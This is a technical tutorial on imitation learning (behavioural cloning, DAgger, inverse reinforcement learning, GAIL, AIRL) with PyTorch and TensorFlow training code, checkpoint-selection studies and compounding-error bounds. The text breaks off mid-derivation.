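# Imitation learning in PyTorch and TensorFlow: behavioural cloning, DAgger and inverse reinforcement learning

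## The problem of learning behaviour from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, learns how to act from examples of an expert performing a task. Each example, called a demonstration, is a recorded sequence of what the expert observed and did. The expert is often a person with a joystick or keyboard, but *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) also counts hand-written controllers and already trained programs. The idea goes back at least to 1988, when Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists later uses in helicopter flight, robot control, game playing and text generation.

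Reinforcement learning, the main alternative to imitation learning, trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase its expected total reward. Someone has to write the rule that calculates the reward; imitation learning uses demonstrations instead of this rule.

### Showing instead of specifying

Good behaviour is often easier to show than to write down. For example, the tutorial *Robot Learning* (Capuano, Pascal et al., 2025) sketches a reward for a legged robot that should run fast in one direction: the robot's position along the track times its velocity, minus the inverse of its body height, which penalises falling over. Because the product of two negative numbers is positive, a robot that runs the wrong way from the starting line collects as much reward as one that runs the right way. The formula is easy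 to correct once someone notices the problem.

It is hard to design a reward for folding a t-shirt. A reward given only for a correctly folded shirt is simple to state, but an untrained robot almost never receives it and so learns slowly. Partial credit, say for a flattened sleeve, gives more guidance, but every term needs tuning by hand. If the terms are badly tuned, the robot can collect partial credit without ever folding the shirt, which Capuano and colleagues call specification gaming. A person can instead fold a few shirts while the robot's sensors record. Some goals have no obvious formula at all. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) mention "socially acceptable" behaviour in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Parr (2024) asks in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior* what anyone optimises when riding a bicycle.

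Learning from demonstrations also has a practical advantage with robot hardware. Early in reinforcement learning, the program's actions are close to random. Capuano and colleagues warn that on a physical robot, such actions can lead to high speeds, an arm that hits its own body, or torques beyond what the joints can bear. Someone also has to reset the scene after every attempt. Training on recordings avoids these problems because the robot does not move until training is over.

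The case for imitation has limits. A learner that only copies can at best equal its demonstrator, and human demonstrators hesitate and overshoot turns. Parr doubts that imitation makes sense in finance, where the reward is money and does not need to be inferred. Several experiments also fit the motivation for imitation less well than one might expect, because somebody had already written a workable reward for their tasks. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained their experts by reinforcement learning on a known cost function, then withheld that function from the learner. Fu and colleagues did the same, and Foster and colleagues also trained their control-task experts by reinforcement learning. Having a known reward allows the learner to be scored exactly.

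### States, policies and costs

Suppose a person steers a simulated robot around obstacles to a target. At each step t the environment is in a state s, consisting of the robot's position and heading and the positions of the obstacles. The expert picks an action a, such as "forward" or "turn left", and the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. If the new state depends only on the current state and action, the process is a Markov decision process, the standard model for both reinforcement and imitation learning. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes imitation as this process with the reward function removed.

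An observation is the part of the state that reaches the learner. For example, a camera image may show the shape of a cup but leave its mass and friction uncertain, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*. Earlier observations can help fill in important information missing from the current one, and engineers often feed the learner several recent frames or use a network with memory. Most of the theory uses s for both states and observations.

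A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. One run of a policy in its environment is a rollout, and the sequence of states and actions it produces is a trajectory. The horizon, T, is the number of decisions in one rollout. Even a short recording can have a long horizon. A recording script in Capuano and colleagues' tutorial collects five 60-second episodes at 30 frames a second, so T = 1,800 for each episode, and five minutes of recording gives 9,000 observation-action pairs.

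The remaining symbols come from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced the algorithm DAgger:

- π* is the expert's policy and π̂ the learner's.
- C(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, between 0 and 1. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better.
- J(π) is the expected total cost of following π for T steps. It lies between 0 and T.
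- d_π is the distribution of states that π visits, averaged over the T steps. It follows that J(π) equals T times the average cost in states drawn from d_π.
- ε is the learner's error rate in the expert's states: the probability that π̂ picks a different action from π* in a state drawn from d_π*.

In a toy example, a car drives for T = 4 steps, the road bends at step 2, and each step that begins off the road has a cost of 1. The expert stays on the road, so J(π*) = 0. The learner copies the expert everywhere except at the bend, where in half of its runs it drives straight on and never returns to the road. In the expert's states, it therefore errs at one of the four steps half of the time, so ε = 1/8. In the runs where it misses the bend, it spends steps 3 and 4 off the road. Off-road states therefore make up a quarter of its state distribution, and J(π̂) = 4 × 1/4 = 1.

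The aim is to make J(π̂) − J(π*) small, even though the learner never sees C. The learner can instead measure its disagreement with the expert, through a loss ℓ(s, π) that grows as the policy's choice in state s departs from the expert's. Foster and colleagues stress that this aim does not require the expert to be optimal, since the learner only has to do about as well as the expert.

Notation varies between papers. Foster and colleagues write H for the horizon and J for total reward, where higher is better. Santana writes π_E for the expert, as do Ho and Ermon. Many papers on inverse reinforcement learning replace the fixed horizon with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so a cost t steps ahead has weight γ^t. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), or about 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

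### Why this is not ordinary supervised learning

The obvious way to learn from a data set of states labelled with the expert's actions is to train a classifier on it, as with any other labelled data set. This kind of supervised learning assumes that the examples are independent of one another and that the inputs the program receives in use come from the same distribution as those in training (the i.i.d. assumption). That can be reasonable for photographs, because misclassifying one photograph has no influence on which photograph comes next.

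A policy influences its next input. If the robot turns left half a second late, its camera shows a wall where the expert's camera showed a corridor, and the robot must choose its next action from that picture. In the toy case, the learner spends a quarter of its time off the road, and the demonstrations contain no example of what to do there. The error rate ε measures mistakes only in states that the expert visited, so it does not reflect how the learner acts off the road.

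Ross and colleagues put the difference in two lines. Ordinary supervised training solves the first problem, and the designer wants the solution to the second:

minimise over π: the average of ℓ(s, π) for s drawn from d_π*

minimise over π: the average of ℓ(s, π) for s drawn from d_π

The two problems differ only in their state distribution, which is d_π* in the first, where it stays fixed during training, and d_π in the second. Because d_π depends on the policy being trained, every change to the policy also changes the states on which it has to perform well. We cannot compute d_π when the environment's dynamics are unknown, so the only way to learn about it is to run the policy and observe the states it visits. The second problem is also non-convex, even when the loss is convex, so a method that improves the policy step by step can get stuck at a poor solution. How fast errors accumulate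 depends on the horizon and on whether the learner can return to familiar states.

Demonstrations break the independence assumption in a second, milder way. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly the same picture, so 9,000 pairs hold much less information than 9,000 unrelated examples. Shuffling the pairs before training reduces this problem, as Capuano and colleagues note, but it does not help with states the expert never visited.

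### Three kinds of access

What a designer can do about those missing states depends on what is available during training.

In the simplest case, the learner has only a fixed set of recorded demonstrations and cannot request more or try out actions itself. Recordings are relatively easy to share and training on them is safe, which largely explains why Foster and colleagues still find this setting dominant in practice.

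An interactive expert answers questions during training. Usually, the learner runs its current policy, and the expert labels each state it visits with the action that π* would have taken. The learner therefore gets labels for the states it reaches, including those off the road. This takes up the expert's time and requires somewhere to run a half-trained policy, which may be unacceptable in surgery or when driving at motorway speed.

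In the remaining case, the learner can practise in an environment, usually a simulator, but the expert is no longer available. The learner can observe the results of its actions and must use the recorded demonstrations to judge whether they resemble the expert's behaviour. This requires fewer demonstrations but a great deal of practice. Ho and Ermon report that their method needed about as many interactions with the environment as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts from the true cost function.

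Five algorithms cover these cases. Behavioural cloning is the plain supervised approach. DAgger (dataset aggregation) collects an interactive expert's answers and retrains on all of them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, introduced the method of the same name, which infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and trains the learner to fool it. AIRL, from Fu and colleagues, changes the form of that classifier so that a reward can be recovered from it.

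| Method | Needs from the expert | Needs from the environment | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recorded demonstrations | Nothing during training | A policy |
| DAgger | Answers about states the learner reached | Rollouts during training | A policy |
| Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Recorded demonstrations | In its original form, known transition probabilities | A reward, and a policy by planning with it |
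| GAIL | Recorded demonstrations | Many practice rollouts | A policy |
| AIRL | Recorded demonstrations | Many practice rollouts | A reward and a policy |

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning differs from the other entries because its original algorithm repeatedly runs a variant of value iteration, a planning procedure that sweeps over all states and needs the probability that each action leads from one state to another. This is feasible when the states are places on a road map, but not when they are camera images. Even after inferring a reward, inverse reinforcement learning still has to find a policy that scores well on it. This step normally takes place online in the environment, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) identifies it as a requirement that cloning does not share.

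Researchers disagree about whether recovering the reward is worth this trouble. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell thought it was. Their *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the problem of extracting a reward from observed optimal behaviour, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their view that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Ho and Ermon ask why anyone should learn a cost function when the goal is usually just to act like the expert, and when researchers often grade inverse methods on the resulting actions. Both positions are reasonable for different uses. A policy is enough if the learner will work where the expert worked. But if the robot's body or surroundings will change, the old actions may be wrong even though the goal is the same, and the designer can use the reward to retrain the robot.

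### What PyTorch and TensorFlow supply

All five methods can run on PyTorch or TensorFlow, two widely used deep-learning frameworks. Both store data as tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. For example, sixteen colour images form a tensor with dimensions for image, colour channel, height and width, and the sixteen matching commands for a six-jointed arm form a 16 × 6 tensor. The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ that turns the images into predicted commands, and a loss function measures their mismatch with the expert's commands as a single number. Automatic differentiation works backwards through the operations that produced the loss to compute its gradient, the list of its derivatives with respect to each parameter. An optimiser then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, in the simplest case θ ← θ − α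 × gradient, where α is the step size. In PyTorch, `loss.backward()` computes the gradient and `optimizer.step()` updates the parameters; in TensorFlow, a `GradientTape` records the operations for differentiation and `optimizer.apply_gradients()` makes the update. Cloning and DAgger need little else, since DAgger repeats the same training on a growing data set. GAIL and AIRL also train their classifier this way, but they can't compute the policy's gradient by the same method, because the policy affects the classifier's output through the environment, and neither framework can differentiate through a real road or an ordinary simulator. They therefore use reinforcement learning to estimate the policy's gradient from rollouts, and pass the estimate to the same optimiser.

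## Behavioural cloning as supervised learning, in PyTorch and TensorFlow

Behavioural cloning treats every recorded moment of a demonstration as a labelled example, with the observation as the input and the expert's action as the label. The algorithm in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) has four steps: collect demonstrations, choose an architecture for the policy, choose a loss function, and minimise the loss over the network's parameters. Collecting demonstrations that cover the situations the learner will meet is harder than minimising the loss, which is routine. Pomerleau faced this problem when he built the road-following network ALVINN between 1988 and 1991.

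### ALVINN

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) describes a first version that took two images as input, one of 30 × 32 pixels from a camera and one of 8 × 32 from a laser range finder. A hidden layer of 29 units led to 45 output units, each representing a different steering curvature. A program drew 1,200 artificial road scenes for training and calculated the correct curvature for each, so this version did not yet imitate a person. After 40 passes through the scenes, the network came within two units of the correct one on about 90% of new artificial scenes, and it drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood.

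In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau replaced the artificial scenes with camera images taken while a person drove. Each image was an input, and the person's steering direction at that moment was its label. The network was smaller than before, with 960 input pixels, 5 hidden units and 30 steering units, or about 5,000 weights.

The label was a hill of values across the output units, with a target of exp(−d²/10) for a unit at distance d from the correct direction. If the correct direction lay halfway between two units, both had a target of 0.98, and the targets further out were 0.80, 0.54 and 0.29. When driving, the van steered towards the centre of mass of the hill around the most active unit, which allowed finer corrections than 30 fixed directions would. The hill also made learning easier, because slightly different road images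 had slightly different targets. With a single correct unit, a tiny change in the image could require one unit to switch off and its neighbour to switch on.

A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings had no examples of how to get back there. Pomerleau had noted in 1988 that the network would need examples of such recoveries. To create them, he shifted each image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, as if the van were up to 1.75 metres out of position. Pixels near the bottom of the image moved further than those near the top, to keep the perspective right. He then corrected the steering label for each shifted image to steer back towards the centre. Each recorded image therefore gave 15 training examples, the original and 14 simulated recoveries.

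Long straight stretches were also a problem because the network would forget how to take bends after training on many similar images. Pomerleau therefore kept a buffer of 200 scenes. The 15 new examples replaced the 10 that the network predicted best and 5 others picked at random. The random replacements stopped the buffer from filling up with the driver's brief steering mistakes, which the network could never learn to predict.

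About 50 rounds of this, or five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour, were enough. The network then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, on dirt tracks, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a time. Pomerleau did not report a run without the shifted images, so we do not know how much they contributed. The method also relies on geometry to calculate the new steering direction from how far the camera has moved. No similar formula gives the right correction for a robot whose grip on a shirt has slipped.

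### From demonstrations to a loss

The loss function follows from asking which policy makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. Under a policy π_θ with parameters θ, the probability of a trajectory τ is

p(τ) = p(s₁) × ∏ₜ π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where p(s₁) is the probability of the starting state and P describes how the environment responds to actions. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

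log p(τ) = log p(s₁) + Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Only the middle term depends on θ. The unknown dynamics drop out, which is why cloning needs neither a simulator nor a model of the environment. Maximising the probability of all N recorded pairs therefore means minimising the average log loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The derivation assumes that the expert's action depends only on the s that the learner receives.

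For discrete actions, the network outputs one number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities: π_θ(k | s) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j). The log loss is then the cross-entropy used in image classification. Suppose the logits for "forward", "left" and "right" are (2, 0, −1) and the expert went forward. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which sum to 8.76. The probability of "forward" is therefore 7.39/8.76 ≈ 0.84, and the loss is −log 0.84 ≈ 0.17. If the expert had turned right, the probability would have been 0.04 and the loss 3.17. The gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the expert's action. Here it is (−0.16, 0.11, 0.04), so a step against the gradient raises the first logit and lowers the other two.

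For continuous actions, such as joint angles, the network can output the mean μ_θ(s) of a Gaussian distribution. For an action with d dimensions and the same standard deviation σ in each, the log loss of one example is

‖a − μ_θ(s)‖² / (2σ²) + (d/2) log(2πσ²)

where the π inside the logarithm is the number 3.14. If σ is fixed, the second term is a constant and the first is the squared error times a constant, so the best θ is the one that minimises the mean squared error. The familiar regression loss therefore carries an assumption, namely that the expert's actions scatter around a single mean by the same amount in every state and every dimension. Where the expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the mean lies in between.

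The network can also output a separate σ for each state and dimension. The loss per dimension is then log σ + (a − μ)²/(2σ²), plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, a prediction that is off by 0.1 has a loss of 0.005 with σ = 1, −1.80 with σ = 0.1, and 45.4 with σ = 0.01. The loss is lowest when σ matches the size of the errors. Negative values are normal, since a probability density can exceed 1. If the network memorises its training examples, the errors and σ both approach zero, and the loss falls without limit. Programmers therefore set a minimum for σ. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues tried minimums of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001 for policies that output a mixture of several Gaussians, and found no significant difference in performance.

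### The same training loop in both frameworks

The two programs below train a small network with the mean squared error. Both assume that `obs` and `act` are arrays of 32-bit numbers with one row per recorded moment, already normalised. In PyTorch:

```python
import torch
from torch import nn
from torch.utils.data import DataLoader, TensorDataset

data = TensorDataset(torch.from_numpy(obs), torch.from_numpy(act))
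loader = DataLoader(data, batch_size=64, shuffle=True)
policy = nn.Sequential(
    nn.Linear(obs.shape[1], 256), nn.ReLU(),
    nn.Linear(256, act.shape[1]))
loss_fn = nn.MSELoss()
optimizer = torch.optim.Adam(policy.parameters(), lr=1e-4)

for epoch in range(100):
    for s, a in loader:
        loss = loss_fn(policy(s), a)
        optimizer.zero_grad()
        loss.backward()
        optimizer.step()
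```

In TensorFlow 2:

```python
import tensorflow as tf

data = tf.data.Dataset.from_tensor_slices((obs, act))
loader = data.shuffle(len(obs)).batch(64)
policy = tf.keras.Sequential([
    tf.keras.Input(shape=(obs.shape[1],)),
    tf.keras.layers.Dense(256, activation="relu"),
    tf.keras.layers.Dense(act.shape[1])])
loss_fn = tf.keras.losses.MeanSquaredError()
optimizer = tf.keras.optimizers.Adam(1e-4)

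for epoch in range(100):
    for s, a in loader:
        with tf.GradientTape() as tape:
            loss = loss_fn(a, policy(s, training=True))
        grads = tape.gradient(loss, policy.trainable_variables)
        optimizer.apply_gradients(
            zip(grads, policy.trainable_variables))
```

The `data` line pairs each observation with its action, and the `loader` line shuffles the pairs and groups them into batches of 64. The `policy` lines define a network with one hidden layer of 256 units and one output per action dimension. `loss_fn` is the mean squared error, and Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. The outer loop runs once per epoch, which is a full pass through the data set, and the inner loop runs once per batch of states `s` and expert actions `a`.

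In PyTorch, `policy(s)` calculates the predicted actions (the forward pass) and `loss_fn` compares them with the expert's. `zero_grad()` clears the previous batch's gradients, `backward()` computes the new ones, and `step()` updates the parameters. In TensorFlow, the forward pass must run inside the `with` block, or the tape does not record it. `zip` then pairs each gradient with its parameter for `apply_gradients`.

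Given the same weights and the same batch, both programs calculate the same loss and gradient, apart from rounding. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the one already stored with the parameter, so a program that omits `zero_grad()` trains on a growing sum of past gradients without raising an error. TensorFlow has no equivalent step. TensorFlow also uses a graphics processor automatically if the machine has one, while a PyTorch program has to move the network and every batch there with `.to(device)`. PyTorch switches layers such as dropout between training and use with `policy.train()` and `policy.eval()`, and Keras, TensorFlow's interface for building networks, does so with the `training` argument. Default settings also differ, including the random starting weights, so the two trained policies will not match exactly.

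Demonstrations need careful shuffling because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. PyTorch's `DataLoader` with `shuffle=True` draws from the whole data set. TensorFlow's `shuffle` draws from a buffer, and at 30 frames a second a buffer of 1,000 frames covers only about half a minute of recording. The batches will consist of near-copies, like the images ALVINN collected on long straight roads.

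For discrete actions, `act` becomes a list of action numbers, the last layer needs one output per possible action, and the loss becomes `nn.CrossEntropyLoss()` or `tf.keras.losses.SparseCategoricalCrossentropy(from_logits=True)`. Both take raw logits. A common mistake is to end the PyTorch network with a softmax layer, which makes the program apply softmax twice. With the logits (2, 0, −1), this gives a loss of 0.66 instead of 0.17, and with three actions the loss can never fall below 0.55. If the network's printed outputs for a few states are always positive and add up to 1 for each state, the network already ends in a softmax.

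Libraries also offer ready-made versions of this loop, such as the `BehavioralCloningAgent` class from TensorFlow, whose documentation cites Pomerleau's 1991 article.

### Preparing the data

The loop above assumes normalised data. A robot's observation may combine joint angles of around 1 radian with positions of several hundred millimetres, and without rescaling the large numbers dominate early training. The standard remedy is to subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both calculated from the training demonstrations only. Actions need the same rescaling, because the mean squared error combines the errors in all dimensions regardless of their units. If a gripper opens from 0 to 100 while a wrist turns by 0.1, a 1% error in the gripper adds a hundred times as much to the loss as missing the wrist movement entirely.

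The policy then works correctly only with these statistics. When it runs, the program has to normalise every observation in the same way and convert the network's output back into real units. Recalculating the statistics from a new data set changes the motor commands that the same weights produce. The data format in the tutorial by Capuano and colleagues keeps the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of every feature in a file beside the recordings, but the safest place for them is inside the model. In PyTorch, `register_buffer` stores them in the network and saves them in the same file as the weights. In TensorFlow, a `Normalization` layer does the same for observations. Actions need the reverse conversion after the last layer.

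Many policies limit their output to the range from −1 to 1 by applying the tanh function, which prevents extreme commands. Mandlekar and colleagues did this for their predicted means. The expert's actions then have to be rescaled with the minimum and maximum, since a network that ends in tanh can never reach a normalised action of 2.5. Some policies instead draw a sample u from a Gaussian and squash the sample: a = tanh(u). This changes the density, and the log loss needs a correction for it:

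−log π_θ(a | s) = −log N(u; μ, σ²) + Σⱼ log(1 − aⱼ²), with u = tanh⁻¹(a)

The inverse of tanh is infinite at a = ±1, so the training code has to clip the expert's actions, for example to ±0.999. Clipping matters most when the expert is a program. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) compared action statistics and found that scripted and reinforcement-trained experts, unlike people, often push their actions to the limits of the range.

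Validation data are demonstrations held out of training to test the learner. The split must separate whole trajectories. If it separates single frames, almost every validation frame has a neighbour in the training set a thirtieth of a second away, and a network that has only memorised the recordings will score well. Mandlekar and colleagues held out 10% of the trajectories from each human operator. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) held out 25 of 225 demonstrations for a real robot arm, spread evenly over nine recording sessions with slightly different lighting. Cowling's scoring program will not run if it finds a validation episode in a model's training set.

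Regularisation means any measure that discourages memorising. Both frameworks offer weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, through the optimiser `AdamW`, with a default strength of 0.01 in PyTorch and 0.004 in Keras. Another measure is to shift camera images randomly by a few pixels. In Mandlekar and colleagues' experiments, removing these shifts cut success from 82% to 43% in a simulated task of fitting a square nut onto a rod, and from 73% to 27% when a real arm moved a drinks can between bins. The shifts leave the expert's action unchanged, which teaches the network to ignore small displacements, whereas Pomerleau's larger shifts came with new labels that taught it to correct them.

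A single frame does not show how fast an object is moving or whether the person has already tried to grasp it. The data loader from Capuano and colleagues can therefore return the images from 0.2 and 0.1 seconds earlier along with the current one. It pads the start of each episode, where earlier frames do not exist, and marks the padding. A custom loader also needs to pad and mark these frames, or it will join the end of one demonstration to the start of the next.

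Mandlekar and colleagues tested the effect of history using a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. They trained it on sequences of 10 steps and, when running it, cleared its memory every 10 steps. With exact object positions as input and 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, history raised success on the nut task only from 79% to 84%. In a much longer task, in which two arms pass a hammer between them, success rose from 17% to 71%. On the hardest task, assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, success fell from 29% to 19% with object positions as input but rose from 20% to 67% with camera images.

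A network given history can also learn to copy past values instead of using the current image. ALVINN's first version had an input that indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and an output trained to indicate the same for the current image. Since the answer rarely changed, the network could have copied the input to the output. Pomerleau prevented this by setting the input at random early in training.

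### Choosing a checkpoint

During training, the program saves copies of the network, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. In ordinary supervised learning, people usually choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, but for policies this rule can select a very poor one.

Mandlekar and colleagues measured how poorly validation loss identifies the best checkpoint. For the nut and hammer tasks, they held out 30% of the demonstrations as validation data and tested the checkpoints with 50 simulated rollouts each. On the nut task, the best checkpoint succeeded in 80.7% of rollouts and the one with the lowest validation loss in 2.7%. On the hammer task, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. The lowest validation loss typically came between epochs 100 and 300 of a 2,000-epoch run, and success kept rising long afterwards, even as the loss rose. Success also varied widely from one checkpoint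 to the next late in training, so taking the last checkpoint was risky too.

The figures for the best checkpoint are somewhat inflated. With 50 rollouts and a true success rate of 80%, chance alone moves the result by about 6 percentage points in either direction, so the highest of 40 such results will usually be too high. This effect is too small to explain a gap of 78 points.

One reason for the gap is that the validation loss, like the error rate ε, covers only states the expert visited. The loss also gives every frame the same weight, although an error of a few millimetres may be harmless while the arm crosses the table but ruin the attempt when the gripper closes. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) introduced a measure that counts action errors only in the decisive parts of a task, and it tracked success in rollouts better than plain squared error. It still counts a valid way of doing the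 task as an error if the demonstrations don't include it.

The log loss also depends on the policy's confidence, which may not affect its actions. With the earlier logits (2, 0, −1), the loss is 3.17 on a validation frame where the expert turned right. If further training doubles all the logits, "forward" remains the most probable action, but the loss rises to 6.02. Something similar may have happened in Mandlekar and colleagues' experiments. Their policies learned a standard deviation for each Gaussian, which counted in the validation loss, but in rollouts they replaced it with 0.0001. A policy whose standard deviations became too small during training would therefore have a worse loss without moving the arm any differently.

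The mismatch is even greater for diffusion policies, which generate an action by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step. Their loss measures how well the network identifies noise added to a recorded action, and says little about the action that finally comes out. Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024) gives results for a diffusion policy that pushes a T-shaped block to a target position in simulation, averaged over three training runs with 500-rollout evaluations:

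| Training steps | Success rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 40.5% | 0.041 |
| 50,000 | 62.8% | 0.097 |
| 90,000 | 50.9% | 0.056 |

The checkpoint with the highest loss was the most successful of the three. In a second task, two arms pass a cube between them. A policy whose loss directly measures errors in its actions improved from 53% to 62% success on this task, while its validation loss changed by only 2%.

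Of these studies, Cowling's has the largest test on a real robot. It compares validation scores with the results of 930 rollouts, in which a low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations. To compare them on the same scale, Cowling measured the average error of the actions each policy produced on the held-out demonstrations. Within each kind of policy, lower error correlated with more success, but no more strongly than the number of training demonstrations did. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict which would do better. Across kinds of policy, ranking by error nearly reversed the ranking by success. A diffusion policy had the lowest error but succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

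In 96% of the diffusion policy's rollouts, the arm never moved. The people giving the demonstrations had often paused before starting, so the policy had learned to keep a resting arm still. This problem could not be detected from the validation data, because the person eventually moved in every demonstration, and holding still was the correct prediction during the pause. When Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. For SmolVLA, a pre-trained model that also often failed to start, the action error predicted success well once Cowling counted only the rollouts in which the arm had moved.

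These results come from one task and one arm, under dimmer light than in the recordings. Some of the differences in error between policies arise because Cowling scored them over different numbers of future steps. Cowling also ran rollouts only for the final checkpoint of each training run, so the study's advice to use action error to decide when to stop training is untested on the robot. Park and Levine's simulated tasks provide evidence against relying on it. Action error tracked success better than the training objective did in those tasks, but success kept rising after 200,000 steps while the error stayed flat.

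Park and Levine also question whether overfitting is harmful at all. In one of their tasks, policies trained on 10,000 demonstrations did slightly but reliably better than policies trained on 50,000 from the same source, and the effect persisted with networks four times as large. They suggest that an overfitted policy stays close to the nearest recorded movement, which keeps it in familiar states, but they have not yet tested this directly.

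Validation error is therefore useful for spotting a broken training run, but the choice between working checkpoints should be based on rollouts. The number of rollouts needed depends on how small a difference in success rate matters. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with 10 rollouts, 7 with 50 and 2 with 500. In simulation, rollouts mainly take computing time. In the block-pushing experiment, ten evaluations of 50 rollouts took about half of the five-hour run. On a real robot, where a person has to reset the scene each time, a practical compromise is to test a few widely spaced checkpoints from the same set of starting positions and record how each rollout fails. The chosen checkpoint then needs a fresh set of rollouts, because the score used to choose it is probably too high.

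## How small prediction errors compound over time

A policy that rarely makes mistakes in the states the expert visits can still perform badly in a rollout. How badly it performs depends mostly on what happens after its first mistake.

### The track example

Suppose a learner drives around a track for T steps. At each step on the track, it picks the expert's action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks a wrong action and leaves the track. The demonstrations contain no recoveries, so the learner then stays off the track. It incurs a loss of 1 for the wrong action and for every later step.

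The learner avoids a cost at step t only if it has picked the right action t times in a row, so the expected cost of that step is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. The expected total is

J(π̂) = Σₜ [1 − (1 − ε)^t] = T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε

With ε = 0.01, this comes to about 37 for T = 100 and about 114 for T = 200, so doubling the horizon roughly triples the total. If someone put the car back on the track after every slip, each slip would add 1 to the total, and the expected total would be Tε, which is 1 for 100 steps and 2 for 200. The error rate in the expert's states is 1% with or without these resets, so measuring it on a validation set of expert data would not reveal the difference.

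For small ε, the total is close to εT(T + 1)/2, which grows with the square of the horizon. With ε = 0.0001, the total rises from 0.50 for 100 steps to 2.00 for 200. The growth is slower at ε = 0.01 because the learner has often left the track within the first 100 steps, and the total can rise by at most 1 per step.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that quadratic growth is the worst that can happen. For any task with costs between 0 and 1 per step,

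J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

To see why, suppose the learner and the expert start in the same state and meet the same random events. Let ε_t be the probability that they choose different actions in the state the expert reaches at step t. Since ε is the average of these probabilities over the T steps, they add up to Tε.

The learner and the expert visit the same states and incur the same losses until they first disagree. The probability that they first disagree at step t is therefore at most ε_t, and the probability that they ever disagree is at most Tε. After a disagreement, the learner may incur a loss of 1 at every step while the expert incurs none, which adds at most T to the learner's total loss. Multiplying T by the probability Tε bounds the learner's expected extra loss at T²ε.

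A disagreement late in the episode can add cost only over the few steps that remain. When errors are spread evenly, as on the track, the true cost is therefore at most about half the bound. The bound is exact when all the errors come at the start. Ross and colleagues cite an example with J(π̂) = (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε, which is the cost of a learner that errs at the first step with probability εT and then incurs a cost of 1 at every step. If the expert's cost is zero, the gap is exactly T²ε.

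They also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence using its own earlier outputs as input. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

or about 29 for T = 100 and ε = 0.01. The same formula describes a sequence of two symbols in which each new error swaps the symbols for the rest of the sequence. A second error then cancels the first, which is why the total is lower than the 37 of the track example. For small ε the two formulas agree.

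The bound is uninformative when ε is 1/T or more, because a policy's total cost cannot exceed T. For the 60-second robot recordings mentioned earlier, with T = 1,800, the error rate would have to be below 0.056% for the bound to be informative. The bound is also too pessimistic for tasks in which mistakes are easy to undo. DAgger exploits this property, which is called recoverability.

### Longer demonstrations contain more labels

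The comparison between 100 and 200 steps kept ε fixed. But a 200-step demonstration has twice as many labelled actions as a 100-step one, so a learner trained on the same number of demonstrations should have a lower error rate. If doubling the horizon halves ε to 0.005, the cost for 200 steps is 74 instead of 114, about twice the cost for 100 steps. If, with ε halved in the same way, leaving the track instead carries a single penalty of 1 regardless of when it happens, the expected cost is 0.63 at both horizons.

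Foster, Block and Misra developed this idea into a general result in their 2024 paper. They measured the learner's error over whole trajectories, using the Hellinger distance. For two probability distributions p and q over trajectories, its square is

D² = Σ (√p − √q)²

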